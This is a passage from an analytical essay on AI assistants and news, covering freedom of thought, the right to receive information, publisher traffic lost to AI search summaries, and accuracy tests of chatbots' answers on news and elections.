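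If the definition covered only deliberate, secret influence that bypasses reason altogether, it would include subliminal messages, which O'Callaghan and colleagues call "low hanging fruit" because nearly everyone condemns them and hardly anyone uses them. It would not include a plain-English summary that a voter reads attentively. Even the businessman might fall outside it, since his users can think about every sentence his assistant gives them.

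A broad definition would also endanger speech. O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that an absolute right such as freedom of thought should always prevail over freedom of expression, so enforcing it could make people afraid to speak. The parliament that wanted to ban AI summaries before an election would almost certainly fail to show that its ban was necessary. But if it could call the summaries manipulation of thought, it could argue that it did not have to show this. The ban would then deprive readers of information on the grounds that it protected their freedom of thought.

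Shaheed's factors in effect put the weighing inside the definition of a violation, so a judge can consider context before finding one. Courts already do something similar with torture, where the ban is absolute but judges still decide how severe the treatment must be to count. But newspapers and AI companies cannot know in advance whether a judge would find a violation. Alegre and Shull would add further considerations, including the scale of a practice, how long people are exposed to it, whether it is designed to bypass their reason and whether they can in practice say no. These would help in judging the slanted summary, whose scale is its most troubling feature, but a longer list of factors without weights would not make the outcome easier to predict.

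O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest building a definition from psychology, by identifying the components of thought, such as attention, reasoning and reflection, and asking how a practice engages them. For example, the law could require that any influence be accessible to the reasoned thought of the person it affects. This would cover the businessman, because nobody can reason about an instruction they cannot see. It would also cover omissions, such as the candidates missing from ChatGPT's answers. But newspaper readers cannot see what an editor has left out either, so the rule would also cover ordinary editing. O'Callaghan and colleagues add that real people are often much less rational than the "reasonable person" in legal tests.

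The most workable approach is probably to apply the absolute right sparingly. ODIHR asks when interference with a person's mind deserves absolute protection and when the qualified right to privacy would be enough. The academic criteria it summarises include how severe the mental effect is, whether the method undermines or bypasses a person's control over her thoughts, how much control she has afterwards and how vulnerable she is.

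On this approach, Article 18(1) would cover something like the steered assistant, at least in serious cases. The slanted summary would fall under the right to receive information and the state's duty to protect pluralism. There, a government can act in proportion to the problem and must justify what it does.

One argument from philosophy would make the right much broader. Some philosophers hold that notebooks, phones and other people can form part of a person's thinking if she has them readily available and trusts them more or less automatically. O'Callaghan and colleagues describe the philosopher J. Adam Carter's further claim that anyone who secretly alters such a tool is manipulating the person's thoughts. Many people now use AI assistants in roughly this way. But every ChatGPT update changes the tool for millions of people, most of whom neither asked for the change nor notice it, and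 it would be absurd to call each update a violation of an absolute right.

Others doubt that freedom of thought needs this much attention. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom O'Callaghan and colleagues cite, is sceptical that it adds much to traditional ideas of personal autonomy and liberty. O'Callaghan and colleagues ask whether current worries about AI and brain technology have the features of a moral panic, in which the public reacts far out of proportion to a threat. In the 1950s people feared that gory comic books produced juvenile delinquents, and later that violent video games led to school shootings. Such panics often assume that mysterious and very powerful forces make people act, and some accounts of "the algorithm" sound similar.

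Shaheed's report lends some support to this suspicion. It mentions a study that used brain scans to identify suicidal thoughts with up to 91% accuracy. O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that the study compared only 17 people who had such thoughts with 17 who did not, and that it needed highly cooperative participants.

Their scepticism is mainly about brain technology, however, and they see the effect of intrusive data collection on thought as a real concern. Whether worry about AI-generated news is a panic also depends on how much AI answers change people's opinions.

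### The state as guardian of free thought

The last of Shaheed's attributes, an environment in which people can think freely, could give readers something worth reading, which a ban on manipulation cannot. Shaheed cites a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights who argued that an ill-informed person "cannot think freely". He also notes that in *Toktakunov*, the case about death penalty statistics, the Committee referred to a "right to freedom of thought and expression" that includes access to information held by the state. This phrase weakly suggests that the two groups of rights support each other, though it resembles the wording of the American Convention on Human Rights more than that of the Covenant.

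ODIHR states that governments have a positive duty to create such an environment. Shaheed is less certain, and reports that it is unclear what the duty would involve. Some of the people he consulted warned against letting states define the ideal conditions for thought, because a government could use the duty to justify controlling channels of information.

He gives examples of what governments have done in the name of correcting thought. China has reportedly promoted its detention camps in Xinjiang as a way to "wash brains" of extreme religious ideologies, and Ethiopia has reportedly held political prisoners in "rehabilitation camps" and forcibly indoctrinated them.

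The risk with AI would be less brutal and easier to defend in public. A ministry could announce that citizens need protection from manipulative chatbots, set up a licensing office and approve only assistants that describe the government's record in a "balanced" way. It would be steering what the assistants say, much as the businessman did, but it would do so openly and claim that human rights law required it.

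Measures that widen access to information and education carry much less of this danger. Shaheed recommends that states support diverse media and open internet access and provide evidence-based education. States already have similar duties under other rights, so they can act without a new theory of free thought. The UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR experts insist that governments wanting to remove or block content must still meet the ordinary test for restricting information, even if they aim to protect people from AI.

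## Surveys and traffic records: who gets news from AI and what publishers lose

The most detailed survey of how people use AI for information is *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. It covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to fg-zettelkasten's reading notes on the report, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026. YouGov filled quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning instead of drawing a random sample, so the researchers disregard differences of two percentage points or less.

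Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, summarises the results of the survey, which he ran with Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher. The trends are averages for the six countries that took part in all three years:

| In the past week, respondents had used generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| for any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
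| to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

### Deliberate use and chance encounters

In the same survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI-written answer in a search engine in the past week. That figure covers searches on any subject, including soup recipes, while the 9% covers only people who used AI for news, for example by asking ChatGPT what parliament did today. A voter who types "pension reform" into Google and reads the AI summary probably counts only towards the 57%, because she would say that she had been searching. The share of people who get political news from AI by any route is therefore likely to be above 9%, but neither figure measures it.

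The 9% figure may also leave out political conversations that people don't think of as news. The hours Adam Johnson spent discussing his ballot with ChatGPT could count as asking for advice, which 20% of respondents in the six countries had done, or as researching a topic, which 24% had done.

The 57% figure for search summaries matters more for the right to receive information, because that right depends on a whole public being able to reach many sources, and more than half of the people surveyed now see a summary before those sources. The 9% figure for assistants matters more for freedom of thought, because a long, personal conversation offers more chances to shape how someone weighs an issue than a few lines above some links. Consent complicates this a little, since people who open an assistant have at least asked for its answers, while people who search haven't asked for a summary.

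### Who asks assistants for news

The Reuters Institute also runs a larger annual survey, the Digital News Report, which reached nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets in January and February 2026. According to its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

The share did not change in the UK or the US, according to *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026). Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. In the youngest group, 17% used assistants for news, compared with 5% in the oldest.

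The heaviest consumers of news, or "news lovers", were the most likely to use AI assistants for it, at 18%, compared with 7% of people who look at the news once a day. They are better placed than most people to notice when an answer conflicts with what they have read elsewhere. Use was also above average among people who place themselves very far to the left (16%) or right (15%). Batista's worry that assistants select whatever supports a user's existing political views applies most directly to this second group.

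Some uses of AI assistants serve the right to receive information rather well. The most common, reported by 42% of users, was asking follow-up questions about the news. A third asked how reliable a source was, a use that ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak. A third cited translation into their preferred language as a reason for using assistants. Translation matters because the right extends across borders, and a reader who knows only Turkish gets little from a German newspaper without it.

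### Trust, convenience and labels

People who use chatbots trust the news they provide more than people who don't. In the Digital News Report, 20% of all respondents trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 44% of chatbot users and 17% of non-users. In the nine-country survey, 72% of those who had used AI for news trusted the answers. The gap between 44% and 72% need not mean that trust has risen, because the Digital News Report covered news from chatbots in general, while the nine-country survey covered answers that people had received themselves.

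The figures also cannot show that the answers deserve this trust. People who already trust assistants are more likely to use them, and someone who has never caught an error may never have checked. People also use AI more for convenience than for reliability. In the nine-country survey, 64% chose a faster or easier answer as a main reason for using AI and 56% chose the ability to interact in ordinary language, while only 21% thought that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. People who knew more about AI's limitations used it and trusted it slightly less, according to fg-zettelkasten's notes.

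People are much less comfortable with journalists handing their work to AI. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 19% with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight, compared with 67% for news made by people. Discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). Someone can reasonably ask Claude to explain a budget and still expect a newspaper to employ a person who has read it, because they know Claude wrote the answer but rely on the newspaper to tell them whether AI wrote its articles.

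Readers often do not know when news was made with AI. In the survey, 24% of respondents said they had seen a label in the past week saying that content was made with AI, and 20% said they had seen an AI news summary in bullet points. These figures depend on what readers notice and remember, and on how many publishers use labels. Someone who read five AI-drafted headlines without labels would have answered no, so the 24% is not an estimate of how many people read AI-written news. But most respondents could not recall seeing even one label in a week, which matters for whether they knew what was influencing them.

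### What people do when a summary appears

Surveys are even less reliable on clicks, because people forget what they did and prefer to look diligent. Across 27 markets in the Digital News Report, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from an assistant to the original news source, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. Most of this gap exists because only 9% of respondents in those markets used assistants for news. Nearly half of those users therefore claimed to click through regularly, which seems high compared with the click rates researchers have observed for search summaries.

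Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on data from 900 US adults who let Pew record their browsing in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. Pew's researchers ran those searches again in April, and 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

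However, pages with AI summaries and pages without them came from different kinds of search. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types "facebook" wants a link and will click it, but someone who asks who chairs the Senate finance committee may click nothing even without an AI summary, because they only want a name.

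Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for individual habits, and the difference remained. For short searches that were not questions, the odds of a click were roughly half as high when a summary was present. The researchers make no claim about cause because their data do not show what each person wanted from a search. Some summaries may also have changed between March and April.

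Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, solved most of this problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group. One group used Google as usual. For another, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the remaining results up. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. The extension sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them quit or found ways around it that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.

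When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites. People whose Overview was hidden made 0.61, so the Overviews cut clicks by about 38%. These searches ended without an outside click 72% of the time with Overviews and 54% of the time without them. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that triggered no Overview, which is strong evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. PPC Land reports that a revision in June put the cut in clicks slightly higher, at 39.8%.

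The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches, so on these numbers they removed around 15% of all clicks from Google to outside sites.

How much of this loss falls on news is uncertain. The participants used desktop computers and searched on all kinds of topics, not only news. In Pew's data, only 5% of AI summaries linked to news websites, and Google switches Overviews off for some breaking news. But Grossman and colleagues found Overviews on nearly every search about what a member of Congress was known for. Newspapers therefore probably lose more visits to their background pieces on politicians than to their daily news stories.

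Google has two main replies. The first is that AI summaries create new opportunities for people to connect with websites. Muscat (2025) reported this reply in *Fewer clicks on links with an AI summary*, after Pew published its results. In the experiment, links inside Overviews brought about 8% of all clicks, far too few to replace the ones that disappeared. The second reply is that the remaining visits are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they reached or how often they left at once.

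People without Overviews also reported being just as satisfied with their searches and finding information just as easily. This makes it harder to argue that readers gain much in return for the clicks publishers lose, although a short survey could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

Fewer clicks can matter for political information even if no publisher loses money. A voter who reads only the summary sees one account of a candidate, and the links beneath it are her best means of catching an error or omission. Pew's 1% figure suggests that people hardly ever use the cited sources this way.

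### How much traffic publishers have lost

The experiment measured the effect of Overviews on a search, while publishers' records show the total loss of visits from all causes. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, cites figures from Chartbeat, which measures readership for publishers. Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer visits in July 2026 than in July 2025, a decline twice as steep as in the year before. Across an earlier set of more than 2,500 news sites, search traffic from Google fell 33% in the year to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*.

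Small sites lost the most search traffic. According to Chartbeat data in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), visits from search engines fell over two years by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for large ones. A site that small may be the only one reporting on a county council, so its readers have more to lose than those of a national paper with a dozen competitors.

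Visits from AI assistants do not make up for the lost traffic. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a Press Gazette analysis in which generative AI tools brought 0.4% of visits to the 50 largest US news sites.

Publishers sometimes cite larger declines. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition authority that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is the worst case, and the company has a commercial interest in the authority's decision.

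AI Overviews probably do not account for all of the 40% loss. They already existed in July 2025, so only their spread since then could have added to it, and in the experiment, removing them all would have restored only the missing 15% of clicks. But the experiment did not count people who had stopped searching and gone straight to ChatGPT. In the Reuters Institute's nine-country survey, people who used AI for information reported using search engines less and, by a smaller margin, news sites less.

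Several things besides AI were reducing visits. In the Digital News Report, the share of people who use news websites or apps fell from 63% in 2021 to 51% in 2026. Television news use fell just as much over those years, from 64% to 52%, which search summaries can hardly explain. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that readers were already losing the habit of going directly to publishers, and that AI is not the root cause. The Chartbeat data that Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* fit this poorly, because direct visits and private sharing grew while search traffic fell. The two may be describing different publishers.

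The choice of starting month can exaggerate a decline. Visits to the top US news sites fell about 30% between November 2024 and August 2026, according to figures in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). But the US held a presidential election in November 2024, and August is usually quiet. The Press Gazette analysis, which found a 37% fall, starts in July 2024, when a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the race.

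Google's best evidence is Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025), which reported in August 2025 that Google's share of visits to 565 US and British news sites had stayed stable for years. But that share can stay stable even when the number of visits falls sharply. If a newspaper's total visits fall from 1,000 to 600 and its visits from Google fall from 300 to 180, Google still supplies 30%. The figure also included Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, which is separate from search.

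Figures that support publishers' case need the same caution. Search had fallen to 12% of North American publishers' page views by the third quarter of 2026, but Southern (2026) warns in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share alone does not prove that search sent fewer readers.

### From lost visits to lost reporting

Publishers' main argument is that fewer visits to their sites mean less advertising income and fewer new subscribers, which leaves newsrooms with less money for reporters. With fewer reporters, newsrooms find out less. AI systems, which do not gather news themselves, then have less to summarise, and everyone, including readers of AI answers, ends up worse informed. Agarwal and Sen similarly warn that AI search could weaken the incentive to produce the information it depends on.

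If this is right, the harm reaches people who never use AI. It would also engage the state's duty to protect pluralism.

An experiment supports the claim that AI summaries reduce clicks. Traffic records clearly show that visits to news publishers from search have fallen steeply, but AI's role in the decline is uncertain. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Wikipedia, contrasts its results with another team's finding that AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit, so the effect also depends on the site.

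The evidence that losing visits reduces publishers' income is mainly individual cases. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". Owners have reasons to blame Google for a bad year, and companies that lost traffic but not money do not make the news. The link is still plausible, because advertisers pay to reach people who visit the site.

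In the best-known case of lost jobs, Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI summaries can explain at most part of that decline, because ChatGPT did not exist in April 2022 and Google introduced Overviews only in 2024. In a review of AI's effects on the media, Colom, Murray and Poblet describe news organisations as already "walking on thin ice" because they depend on social media companies. A newsroom in that position could lose jobs after a fairly modest drop in search traffic, and the losses would have more than one cause.

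Nobody has yet shown the last steps, in which smaller newsrooms produce less reporting and AI answers get worse as a result. Researchers would need to count original stories, preferably about the same councils and courts, at publishers that lost different amounts of traffic to AI for reasons unrelated to their finances. They would then need to compare what assistants told people about those places. In the Oxford researchers' survey of 280 media leaders, executives expected search traffic to fall by a further 43% within three years. This is a forecast by worried people, but it may influence hiring even before any such fall.

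AI answers could get worse even if no newsroom closes. Publishers that see little return from Google can block its crawlers, which removes their reporting from the answers but not from their own websites. Twenty-one popular outlets that Gemini never cited have blocked the crawlers.

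## Accuracy tests: how often AI answers about the news are wrong or badly sourced

Many public broadcasters block AI crawlers, but some lifted their blocks between 24 May and 10 June 2025 to test how AI assistants would use their journalism. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports results from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

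### How journalists scored 3,000 answers

Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity (an AI search service) and Microsoft's Copilot. The questions came from real searches by their audiences, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers did not choose questions to trick the assistants or to be hard. Some broadcasters added questions about local news.

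271 journalists rated 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They marked each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the answer added opinions that were not in the broadcaster's reporting. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The broadcasters' project teams then checked every significant issue.

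The published rates cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The figures below for facts and context come from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Answers with a significant issue in | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any respect | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| facts, leaving quotations aside | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
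| context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

If misquotations count too, 20% of all answers had a significant accuracy issue, and the four assistants differed little, at between 18% and 22%.

The 45% is the share of answers with any significant issue, not the share that were wrong. Only 20% were significantly inaccurate, so at least 25% were counted for another reason, usually poor sourcing. At least 6% had both sourcing and accuracy issues, since the shares for each (31% and 20%) add up to 51%, 6 points more than the 45% total. The true share with both is probably higher, because some of the 45% had neither problem and, for example, only lacked context. For Gemini, at least 14% had both.

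Gemini did worst overall because of poor sourcing, although it made the fewest factual errors outside quotations. 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% made claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini introduced its explanation with "according to CBC News" but cited five sources, none of them CBC.

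The wording of the test may have caused part of this. Every question began with an instruction like "Use CBC News sources where possible", which few people would type, and the EBU suspects that Gemini named the requested outlet without finding its articles. But lifting the blocks gave the assistants access to journalism they normally can't reach, so their ordinary answers may be worse than those in the test.

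Many of the factual errors were outdated information. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one of them gave the date of his death in the same answer. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote instead of the one held a month before the question. Other errors came from leaving out a qualification. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had been able to study only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those.

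The EBU and the BBC also published a toolkit for AI developers, with a checklist for good answers to news questions and a detailed list of errors to watch for.

### Improvement, and tests that have aged

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so its answers from the two tests can be compared. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, too big a drop for chance alone. The share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

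The BBC used different questions in the two rounds, and the second probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. It also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants, which should have made the second round's results look worse. The comparison probably gets the direction of the change right, but not its exact size.

Older tests are now a poor guide to current products. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers have since replaced most of those models. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic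 Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested default consumer models including Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The Tow Center's task was also unusual, since readers rarely need to find the source of a paragraph they already have. The test did show that assistants would confidently name the wrong article, the same weakness the EBU's journalists found a few months later.

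### False stories from foreign governments

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is unusual in comparing AI assistants with ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote two English questions about each story. One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened, and the other assumed the false story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six assistants and four search engines.

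The assistants debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. An assistant failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that assistants failed in 12 of 180 answers (7%) and search engines on 18 of 120 pages (15%).

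These standards are not quite equal. A search page passed if it had one sound link among several false ones, though the reader still had to open the right one. An assistant also avoided complete failure if it expressed doubt only late in its answer. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Roughly 30 of the 180 answers were similarly muddled. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the number of search failures.

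AI search summaries did worse than both assistants and ordinary links at challenging the falsehoods. Google's summaries debunked most of them, while Bing's failed to debunk most. In the Reuters Institute's survey, more than six times as many people had seen an AI search answer in the past week as had used AI for news, so the summaries reach far more people than the assistants do.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context. The first objection is fair, since almost nobody would ask why Ukraine bombed a monastery unless they had already encountered that false claim. The test therefore measures how AI responds to people who have been misled, and can't show how often it misleads others. Google also updated some of its responses, and the questions NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary in Bing. Repeating the test with the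 same questions would therefore show an improvement that might not extend to other questions.

Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found with colleagues that AI models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. This gives some support to publishers' argument that less reporting makes AI answers worse, though the finding concerns fact-checks, not news in general.

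NewsGuard also regularly asks ten leading assistants about false stories. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), the assistants repeated the falsehood 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining answers were correct, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%.

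Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about claims its staff were checking. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok treated AI-generated videos of large crowds of Muslims praying in London streets as real. Grok wrongly answered that Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. Some errors continued after Full Fact published its corrections.

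Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so the 39 errors could reflect a high or a low error rate. Many of them were about whether an image or video was genuine, which is a different task from summarising the news. OpenAI and Google objected to the analysis. The analysis is best read as a collection of cases, which is useful because people do ask assistants whether a shocking video is real.

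### The error rates that American voters heard

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in early 2024, before assistants routinely searched the web, most testers rated about half of AI models' answers to election questions inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 wrote that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows.

Four tests published before the midterms of November 2026 produced six different error rates for AI answers about the news: 0%, 5%, 14%, 36%, 48% and 90%.

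States United, a nonprofit, asked ChatGPT and Google common voter questions about registration, dates and candidates. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI had experts judge answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to more than 3,100 questions about the news. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how the Washington Post had chatbots write 3,000 voter guides.

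The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the Dewey Square Group to put real voters' questions to seven AI products. McQue (2026) reported on the study for NPR the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), except the 5.1%, which comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an AI-written comparison of the press coverage.

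| Test | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February 2026 | factual errors in answers to common voter questions | 0% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | errors in answers to all voter questions | 5.1% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | wrong or outdated answers on how, when and where to vote | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, reported May 2026 | election answers with at least one factual error | nearly 36% |
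| Washington Post, reported October 2026 | failures to find the congressional district for an exact address | 48% |
| Forum AI, reported May 2026 | election answers that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Most of the spread comes from what the testers asked and counted. In IFPG's study, the rate is nearly three times as high for questions about voting procedure alone, because the answers depend on local rules and deadlines. Forum AI's 90% includes bias and the choice of sources, which people disagree about much more than they do about dates.

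The Washington Post's 48% is the share of attempts in which the chatbot did not find the voter's district, not the share of false answers. When it did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all attempts put the voter in the wrong district and about 41% in the right one. A chatbot that can't place an address and says so does less harm than one that guesses. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned an official state election site in 88.2% of its answers about polling places but in only 33.6% of its other answers. A polling place depends on the voter's address, so ChatGPT generally had to refer people to the official lookup tool.

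States United had found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in late 2025, so the 0% is an improvement. But Google's score may partly reflect its switch from summaries to lists of links, which contain no sentences that could be false. The improvement is more convincing for ChatGPT, which kept writing full answers.

Results also vary by product. According to Bot Mutiny, a third of Claude's answers to IFPG's voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Most people use one or two products, so an average over seven doesn't describe their experience well.

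The error rate also depends on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A study for the New York Times, cited by States United, found that between 37% and 56% of Overviews had this problem. These results may be consistent. If an answer makes five claims, and each independently has a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − (8/9)^5, or about 45%. In practice, unsupported claims probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower this figure somewhat.

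ISD asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and five loaded ones for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, for a total of 400 prompts per model. This allows comparisons between models on identical questions, and between English and Spanish answers from the same model.

### Compared with what?

Nearly all these tests compare AI with a perfect answer, which no reader has. A voter who does not ask Claude might read a newspaper, click on the first search result, ask a relative or vote without checking anything. An error rate of 14% would be poor for an election office but rather good for a relative.

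Raters in the EBU study found at least some issue in 81% of the AI answers, but the study did not mix in journalists' answers without telling them. If they had found issues in 60% of those too, the AI result would seem much less bad. Pastorino and Moosavi's study of framing did include human-written summaries for comparison.

The raters also had a stake in the result, because their broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences. In their report, the broadcasters ask for more control over how AI companies use their content and for regulators to consider the prominence of that content. Hiding the assistants' names guarded against bias toward a particular company, such as a dislike of Google, but not against a dislike of AI in general. The share of answers rated as having a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The EBU warns against using these figures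 to rank countries or languages, since the samples were small and the raters may have differed in strictness.

Fact-checkers also have a stake in the results, because their work matters more if people can't rely on AI to check facts. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources. The newsletter Anchor Change, which presented Forum AI's results as a warning to voters, disclosed that its author is one of Forum AI's experts. AI companies' own tests need at least as much caution.

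Errors such as the wrong pope and the missing CBC links are easy to verify, whoever reported them. A stake in the results matters more where a rater must decide whether an answer has "sufficient context" or whether a loaded word is a significant issue. The factual error rates are therefore the safest results to use, and the totals that combine every kind of issue are the least safe.

Besides NPR's test, one of the few direct comparisons is *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher. The study randomly assigned California voters in November 2024 to either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved voters' ability to answer in-depth questions about the ballot measures. However, it had reliable material to work from, which an assistant searching the open web often does not.

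A fair comparison also has to include what happens after a mistake. News organisations make errors too, but the EBU points out that they have procedures for acknowledging and correcting them. When an assistant gives someone the wrong deadline, it publishes no correction, and nobody else sees the mistake. Checking a single answer took some of the EBU's journalists several hours.

A wrong answer can be worse than none. A voter who realizes she doesn't know the registration deadline will probably look it up, but one who got the wrong date from Claude has no reason to. IFPG judged that 5.9% of the answers about voting procedure contained errors that could mislead someone, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Only 8% of US voters told Pew Research Center in October 2026 that they had used a chatbot for election information, which limits the damage for now.

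### Which faults touch the right to receive information

If the right to receive information means at least that readers should be able to catch errors, missing and false sources are among the most serious faults. A careful reader can catch Gemini misstating a law if it links to the law, but not if it attributes the claim to "sources such as RTBF" and gives no link. Assistants also invented web addresses that looked like real pages on broadcasters' sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed these links would think it had quietly deleted its articles on divisive subjects.

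In English, assistants gave answers without any direct source less often than they did across all languages combined. A Georgian speaker is therefore less likely than an English speaker to be able to check an answer, which is relevant to the UN Human Rights Committee's concern for linguistic minorities. The Georgian broadcaster GPB noted that most answers relied on English-language summaries even when its journalists had asked for GPB's own reporting.

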